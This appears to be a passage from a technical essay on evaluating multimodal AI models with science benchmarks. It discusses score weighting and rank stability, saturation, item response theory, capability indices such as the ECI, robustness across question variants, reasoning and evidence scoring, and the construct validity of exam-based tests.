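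| Four subject-and-format groups equal | 56.6% | 41.1% | 42.4% | 40.7% | 20.8% |

Claude moves ahead of Qwen2-VL into second place in the last row, which gives equal weight to the four combinations of subject and answer format. Qwen2-VL beats Claude only in physics multiple choice, by 5.7 points. That group makes up 60% of MMSciBench, so Qwen2-VL has the higher overall accuracy even though Claude leads by 1.5, 2.5 and 6.8 points in the other three. If those three shared the remaining weight equally, Claude would be ahead whenever physics multiple choice counted for less than about 39% of the score.

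Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the result depends on how the builder divides the items. The third row also gives four groups a quarter each, but it splits each subject by pictures instead of format, and Qwen2-VL stays second. Equal weighting also gives small groups more influence, which makes the total less precise. Claude's lead of 1.3 points in the last row is within sampling error, so it doesn't show that Claude is the better model.

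*The General Stability of Ranking (2026)* describes how to summarise this sensitivity by measuring the share of all possible weightings that produce a given ranking. A looser version also counts weightings that produce nearly the same ranking. The method can also compare two models. If all weightings of the four subject-and-format groups are equally likely, Claude beats Qwen2-VL in 75% of them. Gemini comes first in more than 99.9%, losing first place only if physics multiple choice carries almost all the weight. MMSciBench is therefore good evidence that Gemini was the best of these five models on questions like these, but it provides only weak evidence about which was second.

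The best weights depend on what the score is for. As the ADeLe Team points out, relying on an aggregate score means assuming that the test conditions match those in which people will use the model. A school choosing a homework helper might weight topics by how often they come up in class. A laboratory that wants help reading diagrams should give text-only questions little or no weight.

The mix of questions can also distort comparisons between subjects. Gemini scored 66.56% in physics and 56.74% in maths, a lead of 9.8 points for physics. But 36% of the maths questions have pictures, compared with 22% of the physics questions. If both subjects had the benchmark's overall share of 26%, Gemini would score 65.2% in physics and 60.3% in maths, and the lead would shrink by about half.

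Ye and colleagues mention the difference in the share of picture items as a partial explanation for models' higher physics scores. It explains only 9% to 17% of the gap between physics and maths for the other four models, much less than for Gemini. With equal shares of picture items, Qwen2-VL would still score 26 points higher in physics than in maths. Giving both subjects the same share of multiple-choice items instead also cuts Gemini's physics lead to about 5 points. The two reductions can't be added together, because picture items are more often open-ended.

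### How stable rankings are in larger studies

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic (2025)* examines how the mix of questions affects the scores of 15 open models, using about 33,000 English questions from existing text benchmarks. In 29.5% of model pairs, the model that scored higher on science questions scored lower on questions about art and sports. Among pairs whose overall scores were within 5 points of each other, the median overall gap was 1.2 points, but scores in individual subjects typically differed by 4.7 points.

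The same study drew 1,000-question tests from the pool using four mixes, 100 times each. Changing the mix moved a model's score by 3.4 points on average and by up to 5.0. Two benchmarks with the same stated purpose can differ in content at least as much as these mixes did. For example, the original English MMLU leans towards the humanities and social sciences, while 76% of the questions in its Korean counterpart are about science, technology, engineering or maths. A model's lower score on the Korean set might therefore be due more to the subjects than to the language.

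The top of a ranking can be especially unstable. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average score on six text benchmarks. When the benchmarks were given 10,000 random sets of weights, the top model changed in 38% of them. With weights closer to equal, it changed in 12%. The model that led under equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH, the leaderboard's maths benchmark.

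Removing a benchmark can have a similar effect even if it seems redundant. MMLU-Pro's ranking of the models was almost the same as that of another of the six benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings). Yet when Sha and Zhao left MMLU-Pro out, the overall leader dropped to fourth. This would matter to someone picking a winner, but a shortlist would hardly change, since nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. They also found that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights did.

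Other rankings are robust to changes in scoring. *BankerToolBench (2026)* tests AI agents on investment-banking tasks and scores their work against weighted criteria. The paper recalculates the ranking with three other sets of weights, then triples the weight of one category at a time. GPT-5.4 comes first every time. This check needs no new model runs, so any benchmark builder can do it.

### Saturation and floor effects

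Even with well-chosen weights, the difference in ability that a percentage point represents varies along the scale. A model that scores 55% makes 10% fewer mistakes than one that scores 50%, while a model that scores 95% makes half as many as one that scores 90%. A 5-point gap therefore usually reflects a larger difference in ability near the top of the scale, unless many of the remaining mistakes come from faulty answer keys.

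A benchmark can't separate models if it is far too hard or far too easy for them. The first problem is called a floor effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the first GPT model and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on the very hard maths problems in FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The second problem is saturation, in which the best models all score close to the highest achievable mark.

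Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to its apparent ceiling. If the top scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated, and better models may eventually get measurably different scores on it. They found that nearly half of 60 text-only benchmarks were saturated. Older benchmarks were saturated more often, expert-curated ones less often, and keeping the test data private made little difference.

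The proportion depends heavily on how they measured saturation. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE of the gap}}$$

Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error in their saturation index as if a benchmark with $N$ items had only $\sqrt{N}$, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. If the top model scores 81% on 1,000 items and the fifth scores 76%, the index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With the actual number of items, it would be below 0.001, or very low saturation. When they tried the full item counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five possible bands, though the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from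 stagnation by itself.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking (2025)* uses the simpler test of whether any model has reached 80%. By November 2025, at least one model had done so on nearly all the pre-2025 reasoning benchmarks in the paper's survey. This shows how quickly models improve, but a benchmark with a top score of 80% may still distinguish well between models.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT), which researchers developed for educational testing, places test-takers and questions on a common scale. Its two-parameter form gives the probability that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly as

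$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, $a_j$, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability around that point. The table shows what the formula predicts for two models with abilities of 0 and 1:

| Item | Difficulty | Discrimination | Weaker model | Stronger model |
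|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched to the models | 0.5 | 1 | 38% | 62% |
| Poor at separating models | 0.5 | 0.3 | 46% | 54% |
| Too easy | −4 | 1 | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| Too hard | 5 | 1 | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but the gap in accuracy ranges from 1 to 24 points. On a benchmark where every item has a discrimination of 1, raising accuracy from 50% to 55% takes 0.20 units of ability, and raising it from 90% to 95% takes 0.75.

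IRT also gives each item an information value, which measures how precisely the item measures a model's ability. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, information is the inverse of the squared standard error. For the formula above, it equals $a^2P(1-P)$. If an item has a discrimination of 1, this is 0.25 when a model gets it right half the time and 0.0475 when the model gets it right 95% of the time. A benchmark on which a model scores 95% therefore needs about five times as many items as one on which it scores 50% to measure the model's ability equally well.

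Benchmark builders can shorten a test by keeping only its most informative questions. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory (2026)* selects 3% of the questions in MMMU this way, and their results order models with a rank correlation of 0.9 to the full benchmark. This would make an expensive benchmark much cheaper to run, but models with similar scores could still swap places.

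The method needs many test-takers to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination. School exams have thousands of candidates, but AI benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of different models, so the estimates are less precise, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models (2026)* points out. That paper gets more information from each multiple-choice answer by using the probability the model assigned to the right option instead of a score of 1 or 0. A model that assigned the right option a probability of 45% then gets more credit than one that assigned it 5%, even if both chose a wrong option. This works only if the tester can see those probabilities.

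The usual settings can also hide faulty items. When an item has a wrong answer key, stronger models may fail it more often than weaker ones, which would give it a negative discrimination. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models (2026)* follows the standard practice of not allowing negative values, so such an item would look uninformative. A builder who wants to find wrong keys should lift the restriction or check separately for items on which stronger models do worse.

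### Indices that combine many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, applies the IRT formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items. This puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. If models A and B both took one benchmark, and B and C both took another, A and C can be compared through B's results. Ho and colleagues introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks.

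The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty but different slopes, where the slope plays the part of discrimination:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
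| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A ten-point difference in ECI corresponds to 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Averaging the raw scores would therefore give ARC-AGI more than twice as much influence on the gaps between these models, even though both benchmarks nominally have equal weight. The ECI accounts for these differences in slope. It also leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes provide little information about ability. ECI scores come with 90% uncertainty intervals.

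Artificial Analysis instead sets the weights of its Intelligence Index by hand. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the total each. The 40 physics problems from CritPt v2 count for 10%, as do the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, so one CritPt problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. These weights are at least deliberate and public. But the index mainly tests text, and the company reports visual reasoning separately, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can read a circuit diagram.

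The index also changes over time. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three of its tests with newer versions, dropped another, and gave more weight to tasks that models carry out as agents. Such an update can change the score of an unchanged model, so scores are comparable only within the same version of the index.

### Objections to a single ability scale

Both indices summarize a model's capabilities in one number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture them and say they chose it for simplicity. There is good evidence that a single number works as an approximation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital (2026)* compares the ECI with an index built from other benchmarks and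 finds a rank correlation of 0.97 across 118 model versions.

Sha and Zhao measure how many independent things a set of scores captures with what they call effective dimensionality:

$$\text{ED} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variation between models that lies along one independent direction. ED is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 6 if six directions have equal shares. The six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard have an ED of 1.7. The 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro have an ED of 1.1, and models rank in almost the same order on its maths and physics questions.

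These correlations partly reflect how different the models are. A set that includes small, old models and large, new ones will show strong agreement between benchmarks, because the newest models beat the oldest at nearly everything. Agreement can be much weaker among the models someone would choose between. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, scores on MATH and the reasoning benchmark MuSR had a correlation of about 0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a subset of 188 that included many of the best-known ones.

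A single capability scale fits some kinds of task poorly, including visual ones. On GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark, Ho and colleagues found that Gemini models did better than their overall capability predicted and several Claude models did worse. On a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar pattern across the whole dataset. One general dimension accounts for about half the variation in scores. A second dimension, of borderline statistical significance, separates models that are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced maths from models with the opposite profile. Claude models from 2024 and 2025 are at one end of this second dimension.

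Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general dimension. Models may have a single underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Under the second explanation, a model's general index predicts how well it reads diagrams only while developers keep working on diagrams.

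*A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index (2026)* rates each model on four abilities instead of one. It also includes human results, which fit a single scale badly because most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern. The four-ability version predicts held-out scores much better than the one-ability version. However, only 6% of the possible scores are available, and the method can't determine a unique set of ability values without added assumptions, such as that newer models in a family tend to be better than older ones.

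That method also assumes that a strong ability can make up for a weak one. This assumption is doubtful for image-dependent science questions, since more physics knowledge won't help a model that can't identify the direction of the current in a diagram. A version that requires all of a benchmark's abilities at once would suit such questions better, but it failed to produce a stable solution.

Another objection is that equal gaps on the ECI scale may not represent equal gains in capability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing comes from the statistical assumptions, as it does with IQ. This seems right, because a curve other than the logistic could fit the same scores and stretch some parts of the scale more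 than others, while leaving the order of the models mostly unchanged. Claims about which model is ahead are therefore safer than claims about how far ahead it is, or whether progress is speeding up.

### What to report with the headline score

A single accuracy figure still has advantages. It requires nothing beyond the run, anyone with the answers can recalculate it, and it doesn't depend on a statistical model. It is also hard to manipulate after the results are in, because the benchmark's weighting was fixed at publication. If only subscores were reported, Alibaba could truthfully advertise Qwen2-VL as the best of the five models at multiple-choice physics, where it scored 71.07% to Gemini's 70.41%.

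A single index can also predict how models rank on benchmarks it doesn't include. *Balance of Benchmarks (2026)* tests an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index on four such benchmarks. The index predicted the models' rankings with a correlation of 0.89. It was much worse at predicting which models would do unusually well or badly for their general level, with a correlation of 0.37. Such an index is therefore more reliable for choosing a model for general use than for choosing one for a particular job, such as reading graphs.

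Along with the overall accuracy, a benchmark builder should report the number of items, the chance level and each model's accuracy for every combination of subject, format and picture use. MMSciBench has eight such combinations, but Ye and colleagues give accuracies only by subject and format or by subject and picture use, so readers can't adjust for all three at once.

The builder should also choose one or two alternative weightings before running any models, then report whether the ranking changes under them. If the benchmark has several variants of each question, worst-case accuracy is worth reporting too, because models can rank differently on it than on average accuracy. The most useful step is to publish a file with each model's mark on every item. For MMSciBench, that file would contain 4,482 ones and zeros per model, enough for readers to apply their own weights, run paired tests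 or fit an IRT model.

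## Checking the reasoning behind right and wrong answers

Marking each answer right or wrong does not show how the model reached it. A right answer may come from a sound method, a memorised solution or a guess, and a wrong one from a misread label or a faulty argument. A builder who wants to know what a model is bad at has to tell these causes apart.

### Asking the same question ten ways

One way to test a right answer is to change the details of the question and ask again. *Sci-ρ* (Azmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) does this with 606 question templates in maths, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science. Each template is a short program that varies the numbers, shapes, colours, arrangement of objects or type of function, then draws a matching picture and calculates the answer. Ten variants of each template in seven languages make 42,420 questions, which the team put to 17 models.

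Average accuracy counts every variant separately. Worst-case accuracy is the share of templates that a model answers correctly in all ten variants:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} m_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of templates and $m_{ij}$ is the mark on variant $j$ of template $i$. The minimum is 1 only if the model answers every variant correctly. The table gives results for the 199 maths templates in English. Its last column gives the worst-case figure we would expect if a model's mistakes fell on variants at random.

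| Model | Average | Worst case | Worst case if mistakes were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.3% | 72.4% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2% | 66.3% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% | 60.3% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.4% | 33.7% | 3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.8% | 35.2% | 1% |

GPT-5.4 solves all ten variants of 72.4% of the templates. If its mistakes were independent, it would do so for only $0.903^{10}$, or 36%, so its failures cluster in certain templates. On the 27.6% of templates where it fails at least one variant, it gets an average of 3.5 out of ten wrong.

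How a model's mistakes cluster across templates can change which of two models looks better. Llama 4 Scout leads InternVL3.5-8B by 6.6 points on average but trails it in the worst case, because its mistakes, though fewer, are spread over more templates. That worst-case gap is only three templates and could easily be chance. The effect of clustering is clearer for two Qwen models in chemistry. Qwen3.5-122B averages 88.0% and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B 90.9%, but their worst-case scores are 43.1% and 65.7%, a difference of 31 templates out of 137.

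Worst-case accuracy can only fall as the number of variants rises, so a score based on ten variants isn't comparable with one based on five. Random slips also lower it, which makes them look like a lack of robustness. Azmi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off and at temperature 1, so some of its slips may be random. If a model got each variant right 97% of the time and its slips were purely random, its worst-case accuracy over ten variants would be 74%. Running a single variant ten times would show how much of the drop comes from random slips. They can't explain the whole drop, because Gemini 2.5 Pro ran at temperature 0 and its accuracy still fell by 20 points.

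The kind of change also affects accuracy. GPT-5.4 got 5.5% of questions wrong when the numbers varied and 37% when the colours did, although only 100 questions varied the colours. Questions with varying shapes or arrangements accounted for 252 of its 463 wrong answers in English. Language made little difference to GPT-5.4, whose worst-case accuracy ranged from 72.6% to 75.6% across the seven languages. But InternVL3.5-14B's worst-case accuracy fell from 22.4% in English to 9.8% in Swahili.

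One template shows a parabola and a line that cuts it at points A and B. The model has to find the x-coordinate of T, the point on the curve where the tangent is parallel to AB. GPT-5.4 correctly found −0.40 in one variant but failed another where the answer was 0.01. In the failed variant, it began an exact calculation correctly but didn't finish it. Azmi and colleagues think the drawing, in which T seems to lie at zero, distracted it. The second variant is also much harder to pass because answers must be within 1% of the key, which allows an error of 0.004 for −0.40 but only 0.0001 for 0.01.

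### Marking the steps

A benchmark that includes worked solutions can also give marks for the steps. Recall is the share of steps in the worked solution that the model's response covers. Precision is the share of the model's own steps that are valid. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

GPT-5.4's maths solutions had a precision of 91.1%, a recall of 87.8% and an average F1 of 88.0%. The average F1 falls to 67.8% when only the lowest score among each template's ten variants is counted, so the model's written reasoning varies between variants much as its answers do.

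A valid solution can score badly if it uses a different method from the worked solution. In the variant that GPT-5.4 solved, the parabola is $y = x^2 + 2$, with A at $x = -2.48$ and B at $x = 1.68$. A worked solution might have five steps: read the equation, read the two points, calculate the slope of AB as −0.80, differentiate to get $2x$, and solve $2x = -0.80$. On a parabola like this one, the tangent parallel to AB touches the curve at the x-value midway between A and B. A student who knows this can average −2.48 and 1.68 to get −0.40. This shortcut shares only one of the five steps, reading the points, so its recall is 20% and its F1 is 33% even with perfect precision.

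The judge's instructions in *Sci-ρ* count a step as covered only if the model performs the same operation, so a model that uses a different valid method can be marked as missing steps. Precision is less affected, since the judge may accept a correct intermediate result that the worked solution leaves out. Benchmark builders could reduce the problem by recording several worked solutions per item and scoring against the best match.

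The choice of judge also affects the result. GPT-5.4 marked its own steps in the main results, so Azmi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark them again. The average F1 for maths fell by only 1.5 points, but the worst-case F1 for computer science fell from 75.1% to 66.0%.

Other benchmarks rate the reasoning as a whole, and these ratings can be harder to interpret. On SciVQR, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o compare models' reasoning with experts' solutions and give marks out of ten for five qualities. MiMo-VL-7B, a small open model, answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o (69.2% against 60.7%) but got a lower reasoning score (5.6 against 6.2). The whole difference comes from the marks for avoiding repetition, where MiMo scored 3.6 and GPT-4o 7.8, though repetition doesn't make a solution wrong. Without those marks, MiMo would lead 6.1 to 5.8.

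Mukherjee and Ghosh report that Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 got almost the same reasoning rating on mmJEE-Eval, 7.07 and 7.08 out of ten, although their accuracies were 40.4% and 83.9%. They conclude that accuracy gaps don't directly reflect better reasoning. The ratings are weak support for this because they seem to rest on very few responses. Llama's four component scores (7.43, 7.71, 7.29 and 5.86) are all multiples of 1/7, rounded to two decimals, and GPT-5's are all multiples of 1/10, as they would be if they were averages of whole-number ratings for 7 and 10 responses.

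### Right answers without the evidence

*Sci-MMR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores models on both their conclusions and the evidence they give for them. Its 235 questions are based on recent scientific papers, and each draws on an average of nine figure panels. For every question, experts checked a list of the observations that support the conclusion and marked where each one appears in the figures. A judge model then assesses whether a response reaches the right conclusion and what share of the listed observations it states, which is called its evidence coverage.

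Eight models reached the right conclusion 46.1% of the time on average. Their responses covered an average of 51.1% of the observations, but a response that states only half of them hasn't established its conclusion. Li and colleagues report that accuracy exceeds the rate of complete evidence recovery by more than 20 points. Their detailed results imply a gap of at least 16 points, since only 554 of the 1,880 responses (29%) stated 80% or more of the evidence.

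Among the 486 responses that stated less than a fifth of the evidence, 25.1% were still right. Some of these answers may have been good guesses or come from background knowledge of the field. Others may have relied on evidence that the response left out, since coverage measures only what a response states. When Li and colleagues gave the model Intern-S2 a tool for cropping and enlarging figures, its accuracy rose from 26.8% to 34.0% while its coverage fell from 41.8% to 32.6%. The tool is unlikely to have made the model detect less of the evidence, so its responses probably just left more of it out.

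A response can state most of the evidence and still be wrong. Of the responses that covered at least 80% of the evidence, 37.4% reached the wrong conclusion. MiniMax-M3 had the highest evidence coverage of the eight models but ranked fifth in accuracy.

### Asking models to find their own mistakes

A model that understands its own solution should be able to detect errors in it. Mukherjee and Ghosh tested this by giving six models their own wrong solutions to JEE questions and asking whether each solution contained an error. When a model reported an error, they had it try to correct the solution in the same conversation.

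GPT-5 detected an error in 19.9% of its wrong solutions and corrected 5.2%. Llama 4 Scout detected an error in 72.9% but corrected only 3.5%. GPT-5 therefore fixed about a quarter of the errors it detected, while Llama fixed fewer than one in twenty, so GPT-5's main difficulty seems to be detecting errors and Llama's seems to be correcting them.

The detection rates are hard to judge on their own, because a model that called every solution wrong would detect every error. A fair test would also include correct solutions and count the false alarms. The reported gains are also inconsistent. Correcting 5.2% of its mistakes would raise GPT-5's accuracy from 83.9% to 84.7%, but the paper reports 86.3%.

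Mukherjee and Ghosh contrast these small gains with the much larger ones from letting a model try each question three times. That comparison favors repeated attempts, because the right answer is picked out using the answer key, while in the self-correction test the model has to decide which answer to keep. The low correction rates are still good evidence that asking a model to check its work, at least in this simple way, did little for the models of 2025.

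### Sorting wrong answers by cause

To find out why models fail, researchers usually read a sample of wrong answers and give each a cause. Three such studies reach very different results:

| Benchmark | Wrong answers examined | Misread picture or missed evidence | Reasoning or knowledge | Calculation | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSciBench | 240 from nine models | 7.5% | 77.1% | 11.3% | 4.2% |
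| Sci-ρ | 52 templates failed by GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 28.8% | 7.7% | None |
| Sci-MMR | 1,014 from eight models | 57.2% | 31.8% | Not separate | 11.0% |

Ye and colleagues conclude from the MMSciBench figures that reasoning is overwhelmingly the most common problem, but half of their 40 questions had no picture to misread. Of the 240 wrong answers, 120 were to questions with pictures. Models misread the picture in 18 of those 120 (15%) and failed to combine picture and text in another six, so 20% involved one of these two errors.

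Using only questions that every model had failed also overrepresents reasoning errors. If one model misread a faint label but the others read it and answered correctly, the question was excluded. Questions that needed a very difficult argument were more likely to be included because all the models tended to fail them.

Sci-ρ has a picture in every question, and GPT-5.4 is much better at maths than the models of 2024. When a model makes fewer reasoning errors, misreadings become a larger share of the errors that remain, even if the model also reads images more accurately than before. The share also depends on the subject. On MicroVQA, the microscopy benchmark, perception errors were the most common, ahead of gaps in knowledge. Cells under a microscope are harder to make out than a diagram of a block on a slope, and most MicroVQA questions don't need a long calculation.

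The categories overlap. In one JEE optics question, the figure shows wedge-shaped pieces of glass, but o3 assumed that the glass had a uniform thickness and did the rest of the calculation correctly. Under Ye and colleagues' scheme, this error would probably count as misreading the picture. Under Azmi and colleagues' scheme, it could also count as a knowledge error, a category that includes unstated assumptions.

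A single decision about how to classify errors can reverse a study's main finding. Li and colleagues assigned causes using a set of rules that compare a model's results under different conditions. Their 57.2% for evidence errors includes 142 cases (14.0% of the total) in which the model received the key observations in writing and still didn't make full use of them. Those cases could just as well count as reasoning errors. Reclassifying them would lower the share of evidence errors to 43.2% and raise the share of reasoning errors to 45.8%.

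### Supplying what the model missed

Experiments can separate the causes more convincingly than labels. If a model fails a question and then succeeds when someone tells it what the picture shows, its reasoning was probably good enough. Li and colleagues ran every *Sci-MMR* question under four conditions:

| Model | Captions only | Figures | Figures and cropping tool | Figures and written evidence |
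|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.4% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.1% | 50.2% | 52.3% | 70.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 36.6% | 26.8% | 34.0% | 60.4% |
| Average of eight models | 38.7% | 46.1% | 50.6% | 73.5% |

The run with captions alone is a kind of text-only baseline, and its score is high because captions in research papers often state part of the finding. Intern-S2 scored higher with captions alone than with the figures.

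With the written evidence, 597 wrong answers became right and 82 right answers became wrong. The evidence helped most on the hard questions, where average accuracy rose from 10.6% to 54.8%. A large share of the failures therefore came from trouble reading information from the figures, but the models still missed nearly half of the hard questions when they had that information in writing.

The 27-point average gain probably overstates the role of visual perception. The list of key observations describes what the figures show, but it also identifies which parts matter, and choosing relevant evidence is part of scientific reasoning. An extra condition could separate perception from this choice by giving models the relevant panels, cropped and enlarged, without any description. The cropping tool is similar, but models must choose what to crop. When they used it, their crops matched at least one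 of the marked regions in 62.1% of runs and all of them in only 12.7%.

Removing information from a question can also help show why a model gets it wrong. Mukherjee and Ghosh ran the 2025 JEE questions in four forms. GPT-5 scored 79.5% on the original screenshots and 62.6% with the diagrams cut out. It scored 61.0% on a text transcription by Gemma 3, but only 27.4% on one by EasyOCR, a program that garbles mathematical notation. GPT-5's knowledge of physics was the same throughout, but someone who read only its answers to the garbled questions might conclude that it couldn't do physics, because bad input and bad reasoning can produce similar mistakes.

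Evaluators can also compare models with different reasoning abilities on the same illustrated questions. On MMSciBench's 457 maths items with pictures, o1 answered 308 correctly (67.40%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 154 (33.70%). So o1 solved at least 154 items that Gemini failed, which is evidence against the drawings being simply too hard for models of that period to read. But the two models come from different companies and process images differently, so o1 may have scored higher partly because it reads images better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ye and colleagues also class as a reasoning model, scored only 37.64%.

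Turning reasoning on and off in a single model gives a cleaner comparison. Guo and colleagues did this on SciVQR with Keye-VL-1.5-8B, a small open model. Accuracy was 43.4% with reasoning off and 59.7% with it on. The gain was 31 points in maths but only 5 in geography. Both runs used the same vision encoder, so many of the model's wrong answers in maths came from too little reasoning, even though every question had a picture. Some of the extra reasoning may have been spent working out what the picture meant.

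### When a model trusts its own text over the picture

A model may also misread a picture early in its reasoning and never check the picture again. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested how easily this happens in ten open-weight reasoning models. They inserted one false statement about the picture, such as the wrong colour for a cap, at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue with the picture still available. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly both without the false statement and with a true one in its place.

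| Condition | Photographs | Charts | Maths problems shown as images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral opening sentence | 94.3% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| False statement, facts in the picture | 49.8% | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| False statement, facts in text instead | 86% | 79% | 87% |

With photographs, the models recovered from the false statement only half the time. They recovered much more often when a written description replaced the picture, so a general tendency to stick with false statements isn't the main explanation. The gap between picture and text was much smaller for charts and maths, which are closer to the material in a science benchmark. Recovery rates also varied widely between models, from 98.5% on charts and 99.7% on maths problems for Gemma-4-26B to 38.7% and 50.7% for ERNIE-4.5-VL.

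Models that accepted a false statement still attended to the relevant object in the picture, but their reasoning almost never included any doubt about the statement. This makes errors hard to classify, because every later step may follow correctly from a single wrong observation.

The study also gives a reason to be cautious about scoring written steps. In more than half of the recoveries in a labelled sample, the model used the true fact without ever mentioning the false one. Of the 2,914 responses whose reasoning reached the false answer, 742 still ended with the right one. Those 742 would be marked much lower if their steps were scored, but would get full credit for accuracy.

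Lyu and colleagues planted the errors, so their results don't show how often models misread pictures on their own. They also tested fairly small models, with at most 35 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

One remedy was to add an instruction to check the opening statement against the image. This improved recovery on photographs for all ten models, by 2 to 15 points, but it also made some models less likely to accept true statements. Qwen3.6-35B lost about a fifth of its right answers on charts. Training worked better. After training on examples of successful recovery, InternVL3.5-8B recovered 88.4% of the time across the three kinds of question, up from 61.1%. A version trained on the same questions with true opening statements reached only 69.6%, so most of the improvement came from learning to check the statement.

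## Judging what an exam score says about scientific work

Benchmark builders often say that their exam questions measure "scientific reasoning". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as how far a benchmark score is evidence for such claims about an ability. Psychologists developed the idea for testing traits they can't observe directly, such as personality.

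Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 conference papers, published from 2018 to 2024, that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing material. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52).

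Small features of exam questions can make scores misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model handles awkward numbers. The numbers are just as convenient in MMSciBench's item about a 10-newton force and a 5-kilogram object, where every answer is a round number.

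### Four claims and the evidence they need

A single accuracy figure can support claims of very different reach:

| Claim about | Example | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| These items under these settings | Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 63.77% of MMSciBench correctly | A sound key, accurate marking and a record of the settings |
| Exam questions of this kind | It would score about the same on other hard Chinese high-school questions | A representative sample, a margin of error, and similar scores on questions it can't have seen |
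| Scientific reasoning | It reasons well about science | A definition of the ability, questions that cover all of it, agreement with other tests of it, and checks that rule out guessing and memory |
| Scientific work | It would be useful in a laboratory | Results on real research tasks, and signs that models with higher exam scores do better on them |

An exam score can be a poor guide even to performance on similar exam questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.45 out of 30 on the theory paper of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, according to *ScienceArena* (2026). On *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a set of instructor-tested questions, it ranked first but scored only 59.69%. The two figures aren't on the same scale because olympiad markers give partial credit, but someone who knew only the olympiad result would probably have expected a much higher score on the second test.

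### What school questions leave out

In the prism item, the examiner has already chosen the question, drawn a clean diagram and listed the possible answers. The student only has to apply Snell's law.

A physicist with real prisms would first have to decide whether the gap between them was worth studying. The beam would appear as a blurred spot on a detector, and a small shift in its position might come from the medium or from a loose mount. The result would be a refractive index with a margin of error. Sometimes the right answer would be that the data are inconclusive, which school exams seldom reward.

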